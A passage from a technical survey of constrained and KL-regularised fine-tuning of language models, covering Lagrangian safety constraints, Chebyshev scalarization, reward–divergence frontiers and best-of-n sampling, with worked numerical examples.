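Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to safety in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They kept β fixed and required the model's average safety score to exceed the reference's by a margin b. The best policy is then the reference tilted by the combined reward r + μg, where g is the safety score and μ is its multiplier. They stress that an arbitrary μ need not solve the constrained problem, so they find the right one by minimising the dual function.

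They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, using separate scoring models for helpfulness and safety. To estimate the dual function, they sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained models for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and the measured safety improvements were close to the predictions. They reused the same scored responses for every margin, so each new margin required only a small recalculation before the final training run.

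*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also omits the training run. It estimates the multiplier from a small calibration set and passes the combined reward to a program that steers the model's responses during generation.

One-shot estimates become unreliable when the best policy puts much of its probability on responses that the reference rarely produces. In the three-response example with a budget of 2 nats, C contributes half of Z, but the reference gives it a probability of 1%. A sample of 128 responses would contain no C 28% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem when they estimated the best possible reward by reweighting samples from the reference. They could not draw enough samples for large divergences.

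### When the network cannot represent every policy

A one-shot multiplier is correct for the set of all distributions, but the network the developer then trains may not be able to represent the policy it implies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out how much this can matter in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, using the same kind of problem as Huang and colleagues, with a fixed β and limits on other scores.

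Their bounds depend on a parametrisation gap, ν. For every possible policy, the network must be able to produce one whose probabilities differ by at most ν in total and whose divergence from the reference differs by at most ν. The duality gap is then at most

(M + β + M · μ) · ν,

where M is the largest size of any score and μ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. A more flexible network has a smaller ν and therefore a smaller maximum gap.

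A small duality gap doesn't ensure that the trained policy meets its limits accurately. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's errors in the objective and in the constrained scores are at most proportional to √ν when ν is small. To make this bound ten times tighter, ν has to shrink by a factor of 100.

Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that ν is small, because large networks can approximate very general functions and developers keep fine-tuned models close to the reference. But they do not measure ν, which is a worst case over all policies. In the three-token example, ν is at least 0.98 because the simple policies cannot come close to an even split between AAA and BBB. A bound of this form would then be larger than the whole range of pass rates, so it would rule nothing out. The theorem shows that a flexible enough network has almost no duality gap, but it does not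 show that any particular language model is flexible enough.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is a form of dual descent that starts from the one-shot multiplier. After each pass through the training data, it samples 64 responses to each of 600 prompts from the updated model, measures safety and adjusts the multiplier. They compared it with the one-shot method on the same Alpaca model, with the same total number of passes.

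For required safety improvements of 3 to 9 points, the repeated updates came closer to every target than the one-shot method, which tended to fall short of low targets and overshoot high ones. Huang and colleagues had reported better results for the one-shot method. At the same level of safety, the repeated updates also produced more helpful responses. In another experiment, they generally satisfied limits on two scores at once.

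The theory doesn't explain this advantage, since its bounds are tighter for the one-shot method. A likely reason is that repeated updates are based on measurements of the trained model itself, so they can correct for imperfect training as well as limited capacity.

### Thresholds on the rewards

Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to stop training from pushing rewards too high. They used two rewards to fine-tune GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a human reply, and the intent score measures how often the reply has the same purpose as the human one, such as asking a question.

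To represent true quality, they averaged several other measures of wording and diversity. They chose these measures because the average first rises and then falls as either reward increases, and did not intend them as a model of human preferences. They fitted a surface to results from earlier runs, estimated that quality peaks at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, and used these values as thresholds.

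They compared five methods:

| Method | Objective | Limit on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of rewards, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the weighted squared distance from the thresholds | None |
| µ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence | At least the threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence | Equal to the threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of rewards | At most the threshold |

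The two methods that minimised divergence reached the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. Under µ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its threshold, which the method allows. ξ-PPO uses an equality constraint, whose multiplier can be negative, so it could push the score back down.

Moskovitz and colleagues tuned both approaches to a similar extent, choosing the best fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten runs and also using ten runs to find the thresholds. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained its quality better than PPO, whose weights suited the original training time.

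The thresholds had to be accurate. With thresholds 10% lower, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With thresholds 10% higher, the KL objective had little influence, and training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. A search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run performed well and saved computation, but it sometimes settled on a local optimum and still needed access to the quality measure.

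The advantage here came from stopping at the right point rather than from reaching a dent in the trade-off curve. All three constrained methods used plain multipliers, and the researchers did not test whether a well-chosen fixed β could produce the same policies.

### Oscillation

All-PPO performed worse than the other constrained methods. In one run, its multipliers and rewards swung widely throughout training, although averaging over several runs hid this. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that updating the policy and multipliers together guarantees convergence only for their averages, even in a convex problem. Releasing the average policy would require storing many models, and the last model may be far from that average. To reduce the swings, the researchers kept each multiplier within a fixed range and used little or no momentum when updating it.

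*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a simple game to show where the swings come from. One player changes x to increase xy, while the other changes y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

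The method bases each update on a prediction of the next one. In the experiments, the program updates the multiplier using twice its current gradient minus the previous one. If the constraint violation is shrinking, this slows the multiplier before it overshoots.

Li and colleagues prove that when the policy can be any distribution, the latest policy and multiplier converge to the solution, and the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. When the policy is a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the policy updates.

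In a test with two possible responses, the optimistic method converged while the standard one diverged, but the step sizes were large. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that simultaneous standard updates would also converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24 instead of 0.6. The researchers also chose aggressive step sizes to make standard training unstable in their test on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. In that test, the optimistic method met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps when the standard method is well tuned.

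Optimistic updates also cannot stop the three checkpoints from flipping. That problem has a duality gap, so the updates have no stable combination of checkpoint and multiplier to converge to.

### Measuring and choosing the budget

Every method that enforces a budget relies on an estimate of the divergence, which can be noisy. In the three-response example at 2 nats, the log ratio is about −1.5 for A and 3.9 for C, with a standard deviation of 2.1 across sampled responses. The estimate from a batch of 64 responses has a standard error of 0.26 nats, and a batch of 1,024 reduces this to 0.07. A program that reacts strongly to each batch will mostly respond to noise, while one that reacts slowly may let the policy exceed the budget for a long time.

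One advantage of a budget over a fixed β is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, because the multiplier adjusts automatically. A reward threshold depends on both the scale and the arbitrary zero point of the reward, though the developer can remove the second dependence by setting the threshold as an improvement over the reference, as Huang and colleagues do.

But a budget does depend on response length, because the divergence adds up over tokens. The policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained for style generated 24 tokens, so a target of 6 nats allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the same target would allow only 0.006 nats per token.

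A budget also doesn't show whether the last nat of divergence added enough reward to justify it. In the three-response example, the multiplier is 0.37 at a budget of 2 nats and 0.17 at 4.4 nats, so an extra nat adds less than half as much reward at the larger budget. A developer who sets a budget should therefore check the resulting multiplier. The largest safe budget also depends on how far the policy can move from the reference before the preference data no longer make the reward model reliable.

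## Chebyshev scalarization

Setting a divergence budget is one way to reach policies in a dent. Chebyshev scalarization, also spelled Tchebycheff, is another. It measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best possible value of every objective. For fine-tuning, the ideal point has the highest possible reward, R*, and a KL divergence of zero. Usually no policy achieves both, so the developer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimises

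C(π) = max{ w · (R* − E[r]), (1 − w) · KL(π ‖ π₀) }.

The first term is the weighted reward shortfall and the second is the weighted divergence. Only the larger term counts.

Among the three saved checkpoints, the highest reward is 2.00, so R* = 2. At w = 0.65, their scores are:

| Checkpoint | Weighted reward shortfall | Weighted KL | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.65 × 1.89 = 1.229 | 0 | 1.229 |
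| Middle | 0.65 × 1.10 = 0.715 | 0.35 × 2 = 0.700 | 0.715 |
| End | 0 | 0.35 × 4.61 = 1.614 | 1.614 |

The middle checkpoint has the lowest score for any w between about 0.51 and 0.81, although no β selects it. The start checkpoint has the lowest score below that range, and the end checkpoint has the lowest score above it.

### Corners instead of lines

On the graph of reward against divergence, policies with the same J lie on a straight line, while policies with the same C lie on a right-angled corner. If C = s, the corner has a horizontal edge at a reward of R* − s/w and a vertical edge at a divergence of s/(1 − w). Points above the horizontal edge and to the left of the vertical edge have a lower C.

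Minimising C means moving the corner from the ideal point, in the upper left of the graph, down and to the right until it touches the attainable set. The weight sets the direction. The corner can fit into a dent in the set's boundary, whereas a straight line would stop at the high points on either side.

This works for every Pareto-optimal policy. Suppose such a policy has a divergence of k and a reward shortfall of d, both above zero, and set

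w = k / (k + d).

Both terms of C then equal kd/(k + d). A policy with a lower C would need both a smaller divergence and a smaller shortfall, which is impossible because the original policy is Pareto-optimal. For the middle checkpoint, k = 2 and d = 1.10, so w = 0.645. The argument does not rely on mixing two policies, so it holds for a frontier of any shape.

For any number of objectives, a solution minimises a Chebyshev score for some weights exactly when it is weakly efficient, meaning that no alternative beats it on every objective. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit this general theorem to Choo and Atkins (1983) in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*. Researchers usually place the ideal point slightly beyond the best values so that no shortfall is exactly zero.

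### Breaking ties

The theorem includes some solutions that nobody should choose. Suppose the developer had a fourth checkpoint with the middle one's reward of 0.90 but a divergence of 2.04 nats. At w = 0.65, its weighted divergence is 0.714, still below its weighted shortfall of 0.715, so the two checkpoints tie even though the fourth is further from the reference and has no more reward.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that ties of this kind don't make any Pareto-optimal policy unreachable. If a weight has only one solution, that solution is Pareto-optimal. Some set of weights gives all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others, but the developer doesn't know in advance which weights belong to it. Comparing results across weights could identify the inferior solutions, though Qiu and colleagues warn that this may be numerically unstable.

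An augmented Chebyshev score breaks the tie by adding a small multiple of the plain sum:

C(π) + ρ · [(R* − E[r]) + KL(π ‖ π₀)].

With ρ = 0.01, the middle checkpoint scores 0.7460 and the fourth scores 0.7464. Any policy that minimises the augmented score is Pareto-optimal, since a policy that dominated it would have a smaller sum and a maximum no larger. However, the extra term tilts the edges of the corner, and a large ρ makes the score behave like a weighted sum. At w = 0.65, the start checkpoint scores better than the middle one once ρ exceeds about 0.42.

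Lin and colleagues round off the corner instead. If a and b are the two weighted terms, their smooth score is

μ · log[exp(a/μ) + exp(b/μ)].

This always exceeds the larger term, by at most μ · log 2. Both terms now affect the score, so the fourth checkpoint no longer ties with the middle one. With positive weights, every minimiser is Pareto-optimal.

Too much smoothing can also make solutions in a dent unreachable. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the smooth score can reach every Pareto-optimal solution if μ is below a threshold that depends on the problem. For the three checkpoints, whose dent is shallow, w = 0.71 still selects the middle one at μ = 10, but no weight selects it at μ = 30. If the frontier has no dents, the smooth score can reach every Pareto-optimal solution at any μ.

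### What changes on a frontier without dents

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, every distribution is available and R* is 2. At w = 0.5, the developer minimises the larger of the reward shortfall and the KL divergence. For the tilted policy at β = 0.5, the shortfall is 1.17 and the divergence is 0.92. Lowering β reduces the shortfall and increases the divergence until both equal about 1.09 at β ≈ 0.47. This policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30.

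A policy off the frontier cannot do better, because some tilted policy has the same reward with less divergence. Changing w therefore traces the same frontier as changing β. The only policies Chebyshev scalarization adds here are the two ends of the frontier, which positive values of β approach but never reach.

Its weight may still be easier to interpret. The coefficient β is the reward gained from the last nat of divergence, which the developer cannot see before training. Where the two terms are equal,

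KL / (R* − E[r]) = w / (1 − w),

so w sets the ratio between the total divergence and the total reward shortfall. At w = 0.5, the policy has moved one nat for every point of reward it still lacks.

Evenly spaced weights can also give a better spread of policies with Chebyshev scalarization than with a weighted sum. For the pass/fail check that the reference policy passes 1% of the time, Chebyshev scalarization with w = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 gives pass rates of 8%, 13%, 18%, 23%, 28%, 35%, 43%, 54% and 71%. With the same nine weights, a weighted sum gives seven policies that pass less than 10% of the time.

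Like β, w depends on the scale of the reward. It also depends on R*, the highest possible reward, which is rarely known for a learned reward model. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use an estimated upper bound in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and point out that it need not be tight. An overestimate leaves the frontier unchanged but pairs each policy with a different weight. If the developer in the three-response example guessed that R* was 3, w = 0.5 would give β ≈ 0.39 and a divergence of 1.79 nats instead of 1.09.

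Qiu and colleagues point out that Chebyshev scalarization can also single out a point between the ends of a straight segment of the frontier, which a weighted sum cannot do. In their example, one action earns rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 on two objectives, and another earns 0.8 and 0.2. Choosing between the actions at random, with varying probabilities, gives expected rewards along a straight line. Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights selects (0.5, 0.5), and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 select (0.6, 0.4). The frontier of reward against KL divergence has no straight segments when the policy can be any distribution, so this advantage matters only for other penalties or restricted policies.

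### Why C cannot serve as an ordinary reward

The penalised objective suits reinforcement learning because it is an average. The trainer gives each response a score of

r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

and the average of these scores is J. C is the larger of two averages, which is generally not the average of any such per-response score.

Taking the larger term separately for each response doesn't work either. For the policy just found at w = 0.5, the three responses have these values, leaving out the common factor of 0.5:

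| Response | Probability | Reward shortfall | Log ratio | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 2 | −0.85 | 2 |
| B | 0.32 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Average | | 1.09 | 1.09 | 2.18 |

Taking the larger value for each response and then averaging gives twice the result of averaging each set of values first and then taking the larger average. Response C has the worst individual score even though it is the best response, so training on these scores would move probability from C to A.

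A trainer can instead estimate both averages from a batch and follow the gradient of the larger term. While the reward shortfall is larger, the update raises reward and ignores divergence. Once the divergence is larger, the update only pulls the policy back toward the reference. Near the solution, updates keep switching between these two directions, which slows training. Lin and colleagues note that, for convex problems, standard methods need on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the best score, compared with 1/ε for a suitably smoothed version. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many steps with standard methods, but only about 10 times as many with the smoothed version.

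However, following the larger term can help training reach a policy in a dent. In the three-token example, the simple policies pass with probability p³. As p rises from the reference value of 0.1, the reward shortfall falls steadily and the divergence rises steadily. C therefore falls until the two terms meet and then rises, so it has no other low point where training could get stuck. At w ≈ 0.64, small steps from the reference policy lead to p = 0.5, which passes 12.5% of the time. With a fixed β, the same steps would either stop almost at once or continue to a pass rate near 100%. A real network has many parameters, so its path may not be this simple.

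### Turning the maximum into a series of weighted sums

The larger of two numbers is also the highest weighted average that they can have:

max(a, b) = the maximum over v between 0 and 1 of v · a + (1 − v) · b.

This gives the developer a way to use ordinary reinforcement learning. For a fixed v, minimising the weighted average over policies is the same as maximising J with

β = (1 − v)(1 − w) / (v · w).

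The program can therefore train on J while adjusting v to give more weight to whichever term is larger. If the divergence term is too large, v falls and β rises. In the three-response example, v settles at about 0.68, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.47. This closely resembles adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, except that the target is a ratio of divergence to reward shortfall instead of a fixed number of nats.

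Qiu and colleagues build their algorithm, TchRL, on this idea. Their problem has several rewards whose best achievable values are unknown, so it needs a second maximisation, over one auxiliary policy per reward, to estimate the ideal point. They call the result a min-max-max problem. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Increase the weight on each objective according to its estimated shortfall, by multiplying the old weight by an exponential of the shortfall and rescaling.
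2. Update the auxiliary policies, each of which pursues one reward alone.
3. Update the main policy to maximise the weighted sum of rewards.
4. Run all the policies to collect new data.

The estimates in steps 2 and 3 include a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, to encourage exploration. After T rounds, the output is one of the T main policies, chosen with equal probability, and the user follows it from then on.

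The guarantee concerns this mixture. With high probability, its Chebyshev score exceeds the lowest possible one by at most an amount proportional to

√(H⁴ · S² · A / T),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. A second version explores once without any weights and then computes a policy for any weights from the stored data. Its bound has H⁶ in place of H⁴, but it saves work when the user wants many trade-offs.

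These bounds are not very informative for language models. The state includes the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible two-token beginnings. The theorem also assumes that every objective is a sum of fixed rewards, but KL divergence is not, because a response's log ratio changes with the policy. The min-max step still works for reward and KL divergence if the policy can be any distribution, since the weighted average is convex in the policy and linear in v.

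This method cannot select a single policy in a dent, for the same reason that a Lagrange multiplier cannot. With the three checkpoints and w = 0.65, v settles near 0.57. At that value, the start and end checkpoints both have a weighted average of about 0.70. The middle one has a higher average, 0.71, so the program never picks it, even though it has the lowest C of the three. Qiu and colleagues restrict their algorithms to stochastic policies for a related reason and leave deterministic policies as an open question.

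This kind of training therefore does not reach every policy that is reachable under the coverage theorem. To reach a policy in a dent, the program has to compare values of C directly or descend on C.

### Experiments with several objectives

The smooth version has the strongest results in supervised learning and engineering design. Lin and colleagues trained one network on three image tasks from the NYUv2 dataset and compared it with a separate network for each task. Plain Chebyshev scalarization lowered average performance by 5.67%, while an equally weighted sum raised it by 0.88%. The smooth version raised it by 8.54%, the second-best result among more than 20 methods. All three methods combine the same losses, so the plain version probably did poorly because it is hard to optimise.

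The same researchers also trained models to produce a whole frontier for 11 design and test problems. Plain Chebyshev scalarization missed less of the true frontier's hypervolume than the weighted sum did on nine problems, and the smooth version missed less than the weighted sum on ten.

Results in reinforcement learning are less consistent. In one Q-learning experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, agents steered a submarine toward treasures, trading treasure value against time. The task has an inward-curving frontier with ten Pareto-optimal solutions, of which linear scalarization found two and Chebyshev scalarization found three. In a second environment, where agents collected three kinds of object, linear scalarization did better, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49 for Chebyshev scalarization.

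The coverage theorem doesn't predict such a poor result, but it assumes that the program finds the lowest score. These agents apply the Chebyshev formula at every step to their estimates of future reward, leaving out the reward they have already collected. This omission can change which action is best under a maximum, but not under a weighted sum, where past reward adds the same amount to every option. The study also found that both versions discovered solutions during training and later lost them.

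Chebyshev scalarization is also difficult to use with PPO, the algorithm behind much of RLHF. PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, typically to within 20% of 1. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried several non-linear ways of combining objectives inside PPO and found none that was both stable and useful.

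One attempt applied a log-sum-exp formula, much like the smooth Chebyshev score, to PPO's loss for each objective. It behaved like a weighted sum at a mild setting, but a strong setting concentrated each update on a single objective and training became unstable. Another attempt gave each objective a weight inversely proportional to its margin over a worst-case value, so small errors in the estimated margin caused large swings in the weights.

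Ambadkar and colleagues argue that clipping assumes fixed weights, whereas these weights change from one small batch to the next. They report no figures for the failed attempts and leave testing a Chebyshev score with an ideal point to future work. Changing v only between PPO updates would at least keep the weights fixed within each update. Their own method keeps the weighted sum but clips each objective separately before combining them. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, it achieved nearly twice the hypervolume of the best competing method, so optimising a weighted sum better can matter more than changing the formula.

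Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, successfully trained PPO with a smooth Chebyshev score. Their agent allocates a city's resources, using a single policy that takes the desired weights as an input. Their method was more robust than three others on the hardest problems with sparse rewards or inward-curving frontiers, although one competitor had a higher hypervolume on most problems. It still struggled where the frontier also had gaps. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until the agent had produced more than five units, and the agent often stopped before reaching that point, wasting the resources. The main comparison did not include the same agent trained with a weighted sum, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Chebyshev score.

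Hairi and colleagues combined Chebyshev weights with a method that searches for a direction in which every objective improves. They prove that it converges to the neighbourhood of a Pareto-stationary policy, one from which no small change improves all objectives. This guarantee is weak in a dent. In the three-token family, for example, every simple policy from the reference onward is Pareto-stationary, because raising p increases both reward and divergence. On recommendation logs from the video app Kuaishou, the method ranked first of five on clicks, likes and watch time, third on dislikes and fourth on comments. The comparison did not include a plain weighted sum.

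Panacea, a LoRA-based method for language models by Zhong, Ma and colleagues, can combine preferences such as helpfulness and harmlessness using a Chebyshev score instead of a weighted sum. The competing objectives in Panacea and the other experiments described here are rewards or task losses, not KL divergence from a reference policy, so these experiments do not test whether Chebyshev scalarization would find reward–divergence trade-offs that a sweep of β misses.

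## The measured shape of reward–divergence frontiers

If the policy can be any distribution, the highest average reward at a given KL divergence depends only on the reference policy and the reward. Knowing this limit lets researchers tell how far a trained model falls short of it. When rewards are normally distributed, the limit grows with the square root of the divergence.

### The square-root limit

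Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The function log Z, which gave the frontier's formulas earlier, is then

ψ(λ) = λm + λ²σ²/2, where λ = 1/β.

The tilted policy's average reward is ψ′(λ) = m + λσ², so its gain over the reference is λσ². Its divergence is λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ · √(2 · KL).

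With σ = 1, a reward gain of 1 takes 0.5 nats of divergence, a gain of 2 takes 2 nats and a gain of 4 takes 8 nats. This frontier is a straight line on a graph of reward against the square root of the divergence.

If the spread of rewards differs between prompts, σ² is the average variance among responses to the same prompt. Differences in average reward between prompts don't count, because a policy cannot change which prompts it gets. Pooling the responses to all prompts and taking their standard deviation would therefore set the limit too high.

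Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that σ√(2 · KL) is an upper limit for a wider class of rewards. They are called sub-Gaussian, and the condition is that ψ(λ) is at most λm + λ²σ²/2 for every λ. The proof is short. No policy has a value of J above β log Z, so λE[r] − KL ≤ ψ(λ), and therefore

gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every positive λ. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 · KL).

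The constant σ in this bound can be larger than the standard deviation. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reference policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.34. Using 0.34 as σ would limit the gain to 0.47 at 0.917 nats, but the tilted policy with that divergence gains 0.72, because the rare, high-scoring response C gives the rewards a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. For a bounded reward, half the range is always a valid constant. Half the range is 1 in this example, which gives a limit of 1.35.

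Reward models usually end in a linear layer, which puts no bound on the score. Mroueh therefore also covers sub-gamma rewards, whose tails can be heavier:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · KL) + c · KL,

where c is larger for heavier tails. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, for example, the best policy gains 3 at 1.61 nats. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would allow only 1.80. The exponential frontier still flattens, but its slope never falls below 1.

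A better training algorithm cannot raise any of these limits. Only a different reference policy or a different reward can.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, so researchers often plot it next to trained models.

To find its divergence, rank the reference policy's responses by reward, and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n makes that response n · u^(n−1) times as likely as the reference does. Averaging the log of this factor over the responses that best-of-n keeps gives

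KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

According to Mroueh, the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible responses, each has a different reward, and the rewards vary continuously. Language models choose from a finite set of responses, so for them the formula is an upper bound. The bound also holds when responses tie, provided that best-of-n doesn't favour some tied responses over others.

The difference can be large. In the three-response example, best-of-1,000 almost always returns C, so its divergence is about 4.61 nats, but the formula gives 5.91. A researcher who plots the formula's value puts best-of-n too far to the right and makes it look worse than it is.

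When rewards are normally distributed, the formula is exact, and best-of-n comes close to the limit. In this table, gains are in standard deviations:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-n achieves 91% to 95% of the possible gain. The tilted policy could match best-of-100's reward with a KL divergence of 3.14 nats, about 0.47 nats less than that of best-of-100.

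Best-of-n also leaves gaps, because n must be a whole number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces best-of-Poisson, which fills them. Before each response, the program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and uses the result as n. Because μ can be any positive number, the method traces a continuous curve.

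In numerical calculations with rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's divergence was never more than 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same average reward. Under the same assumption, the gap for plain best-of-2 is 0.02 nats (0.193 against 0.173).

A developer can make any continuous reward uniform by replacing each score with its percentile among the reference policy's responses. But this changes the objective, because moving from the 50th percentile to the 51st then counts as much as moving from the 98th to the 99th. If rewards are normal and the developer cares about the original scores, best-of-Poisson with an average of 100 draws has a gap of about 0.47 nats, the same as best-of-100. The 0.007 figure therefore applies to average percentile, not to average reward in general.

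### Estimating the limit for a real model

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact formula for the gain that makes no assumption about the distribution of rewards:

gain = β · [KL(π_β ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π_β)].

The gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the tilted policy and the reference. This follows from the definition of the tilted policy, under which log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z. Averaging the left side over the tilted policy's responses gives KL(π_β ‖ π₀), and averaging it over the reference's responses gives −KL(π₀ ‖ π_β). Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the sum of the divergences on the left and the gain divided by β on the right, because log Z cancels. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the divergences are 0.917 and 0.527 nats, and half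 their sum is 0.722, which is the gain. For normally distributed rewards, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to the square-root law.

The researchers then rewrote the gain so that they could estimate it without training a model:

1. Draw many responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. Choose a β and weight each response by exp(r/β), rescaling the weights for each prompt so that they add up to 1.
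3. Subtract the plain average reward from the weighted average. The difference is the estimated gain.
4. Divide the weighted average by β and subtract the log of the average of exp(r/β). The result is the estimated KL divergence.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for other values of β traces the whole frontier from one set of responses. The gain usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, although small values of β needed more. The researchers used 10,000 responses per prompt and values of β from 0.01 to 10 for their final curves.

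They compared this limit with four methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1B and responding safely to harmful prompts with Zephyr-7B. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, was on or near the limit throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it at every divergence tested, even though the researchers searched extensively for good training settings and plotted the best run for each method.

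The agreement between best-of-n and the limit is less informative at the far right of the graph. With 10,000 responses, the estimated divergence cannot exceed log 10,000 = 9.21 nats, and the estimated reward cannot exceed the highest reward in the sample. As β shrinks, the estimate approaches both bounds. Best-of-10,000 reaches the same reward on average with a divergence of at most 8.21 nats, so the estimated curve must lie below the true frontier there.

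DPO's shortfall also needs careful interpretation because DPO was maximising a somewhat different reward from the one on the vertical axis. It learns from preference pairs without using the reward model's scores, while PPO and GRPO were trained on the plotted reward.

### Sweeps of trained models

Researchers saw signs of this shortfall before anyone could estimate the limit. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large had to write positive continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores.

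They ran 22 training runs with different settings:

- For DPO, β was 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5.
- For PPO, the target divergence was 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats.
- Unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, used four different weights on the second part.
- Runs that only imitated preferred responses differed in their random seeds.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" reports each model's average reward and its divergence over whole responses, measured every 100 steps until convergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained directly on a sentiment classifier's scores and DPO had only the preference pairs.

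Mudgal and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 using response length as the reward, which can be measured exactly. Their method, controlled decoding, keeps the language model frozen and trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. One version uses these predictions to adjust the probability of each token. A blockwise version draws K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats until the response ends.

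The language model was a small version of PaLM 2, and the prompts came from Reddit conversations. Best-of-n had a better trade-off between length and divergence than PPO. Blockwise decoding with K = 6 samples performed about as well as best-of-n with n = 50. The token-by-token version also beat DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with different regularisation.

For the two sampling methods, Mudgal and colleagues plotted upper limits on the divergence, which can only understate the methods' advantage over PPO. The limit for blockwise decoding is the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. With K = 6 and three blocks, it is 2.88 nats, close to the 2.93 nats for best-of-50. The comparison stops at 10 nats. For helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, the paper's graphs show win rates from a judge model instead of the reward that training optimised.

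Two training methods can also produce almost the same curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compared its method, KLQ, with PPO by training Pythia-1B at a range of penalty coefficients on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. The curves nearly coincided on both tasks. Both methods could still fall short of the frontier by the same amount. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found PPO well below the limit with a model of the same size on the same summarisation task.

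Some of the KLQ paper's points had less reward than others with smaller divergence. Reward never falls as divergence rises on a true frontier, and the paper attributes these reversals to training noise.

### A second penalty and a moving reference

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, report a better frontier from a modified objective. In addition to the usual penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, it has one for moving away from πₜ, the current version of the model:

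β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)].

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between π₀ and πₜ. The best policy for one update is proportional to π₀^α · πₜ^(1−α) · exp(r/β). DAR trains the model towards this policy by having it imitate its own responses, suitably weighted.

They argue that PPO's limits on each update, combined with its penalty for leaving π₀, exclude high-reward policies. When they added the second penalty to PPO on a helpfulness task, the average reward rose from 9.07 to 9.52 without PPO's clipping and to 9.58 with it.

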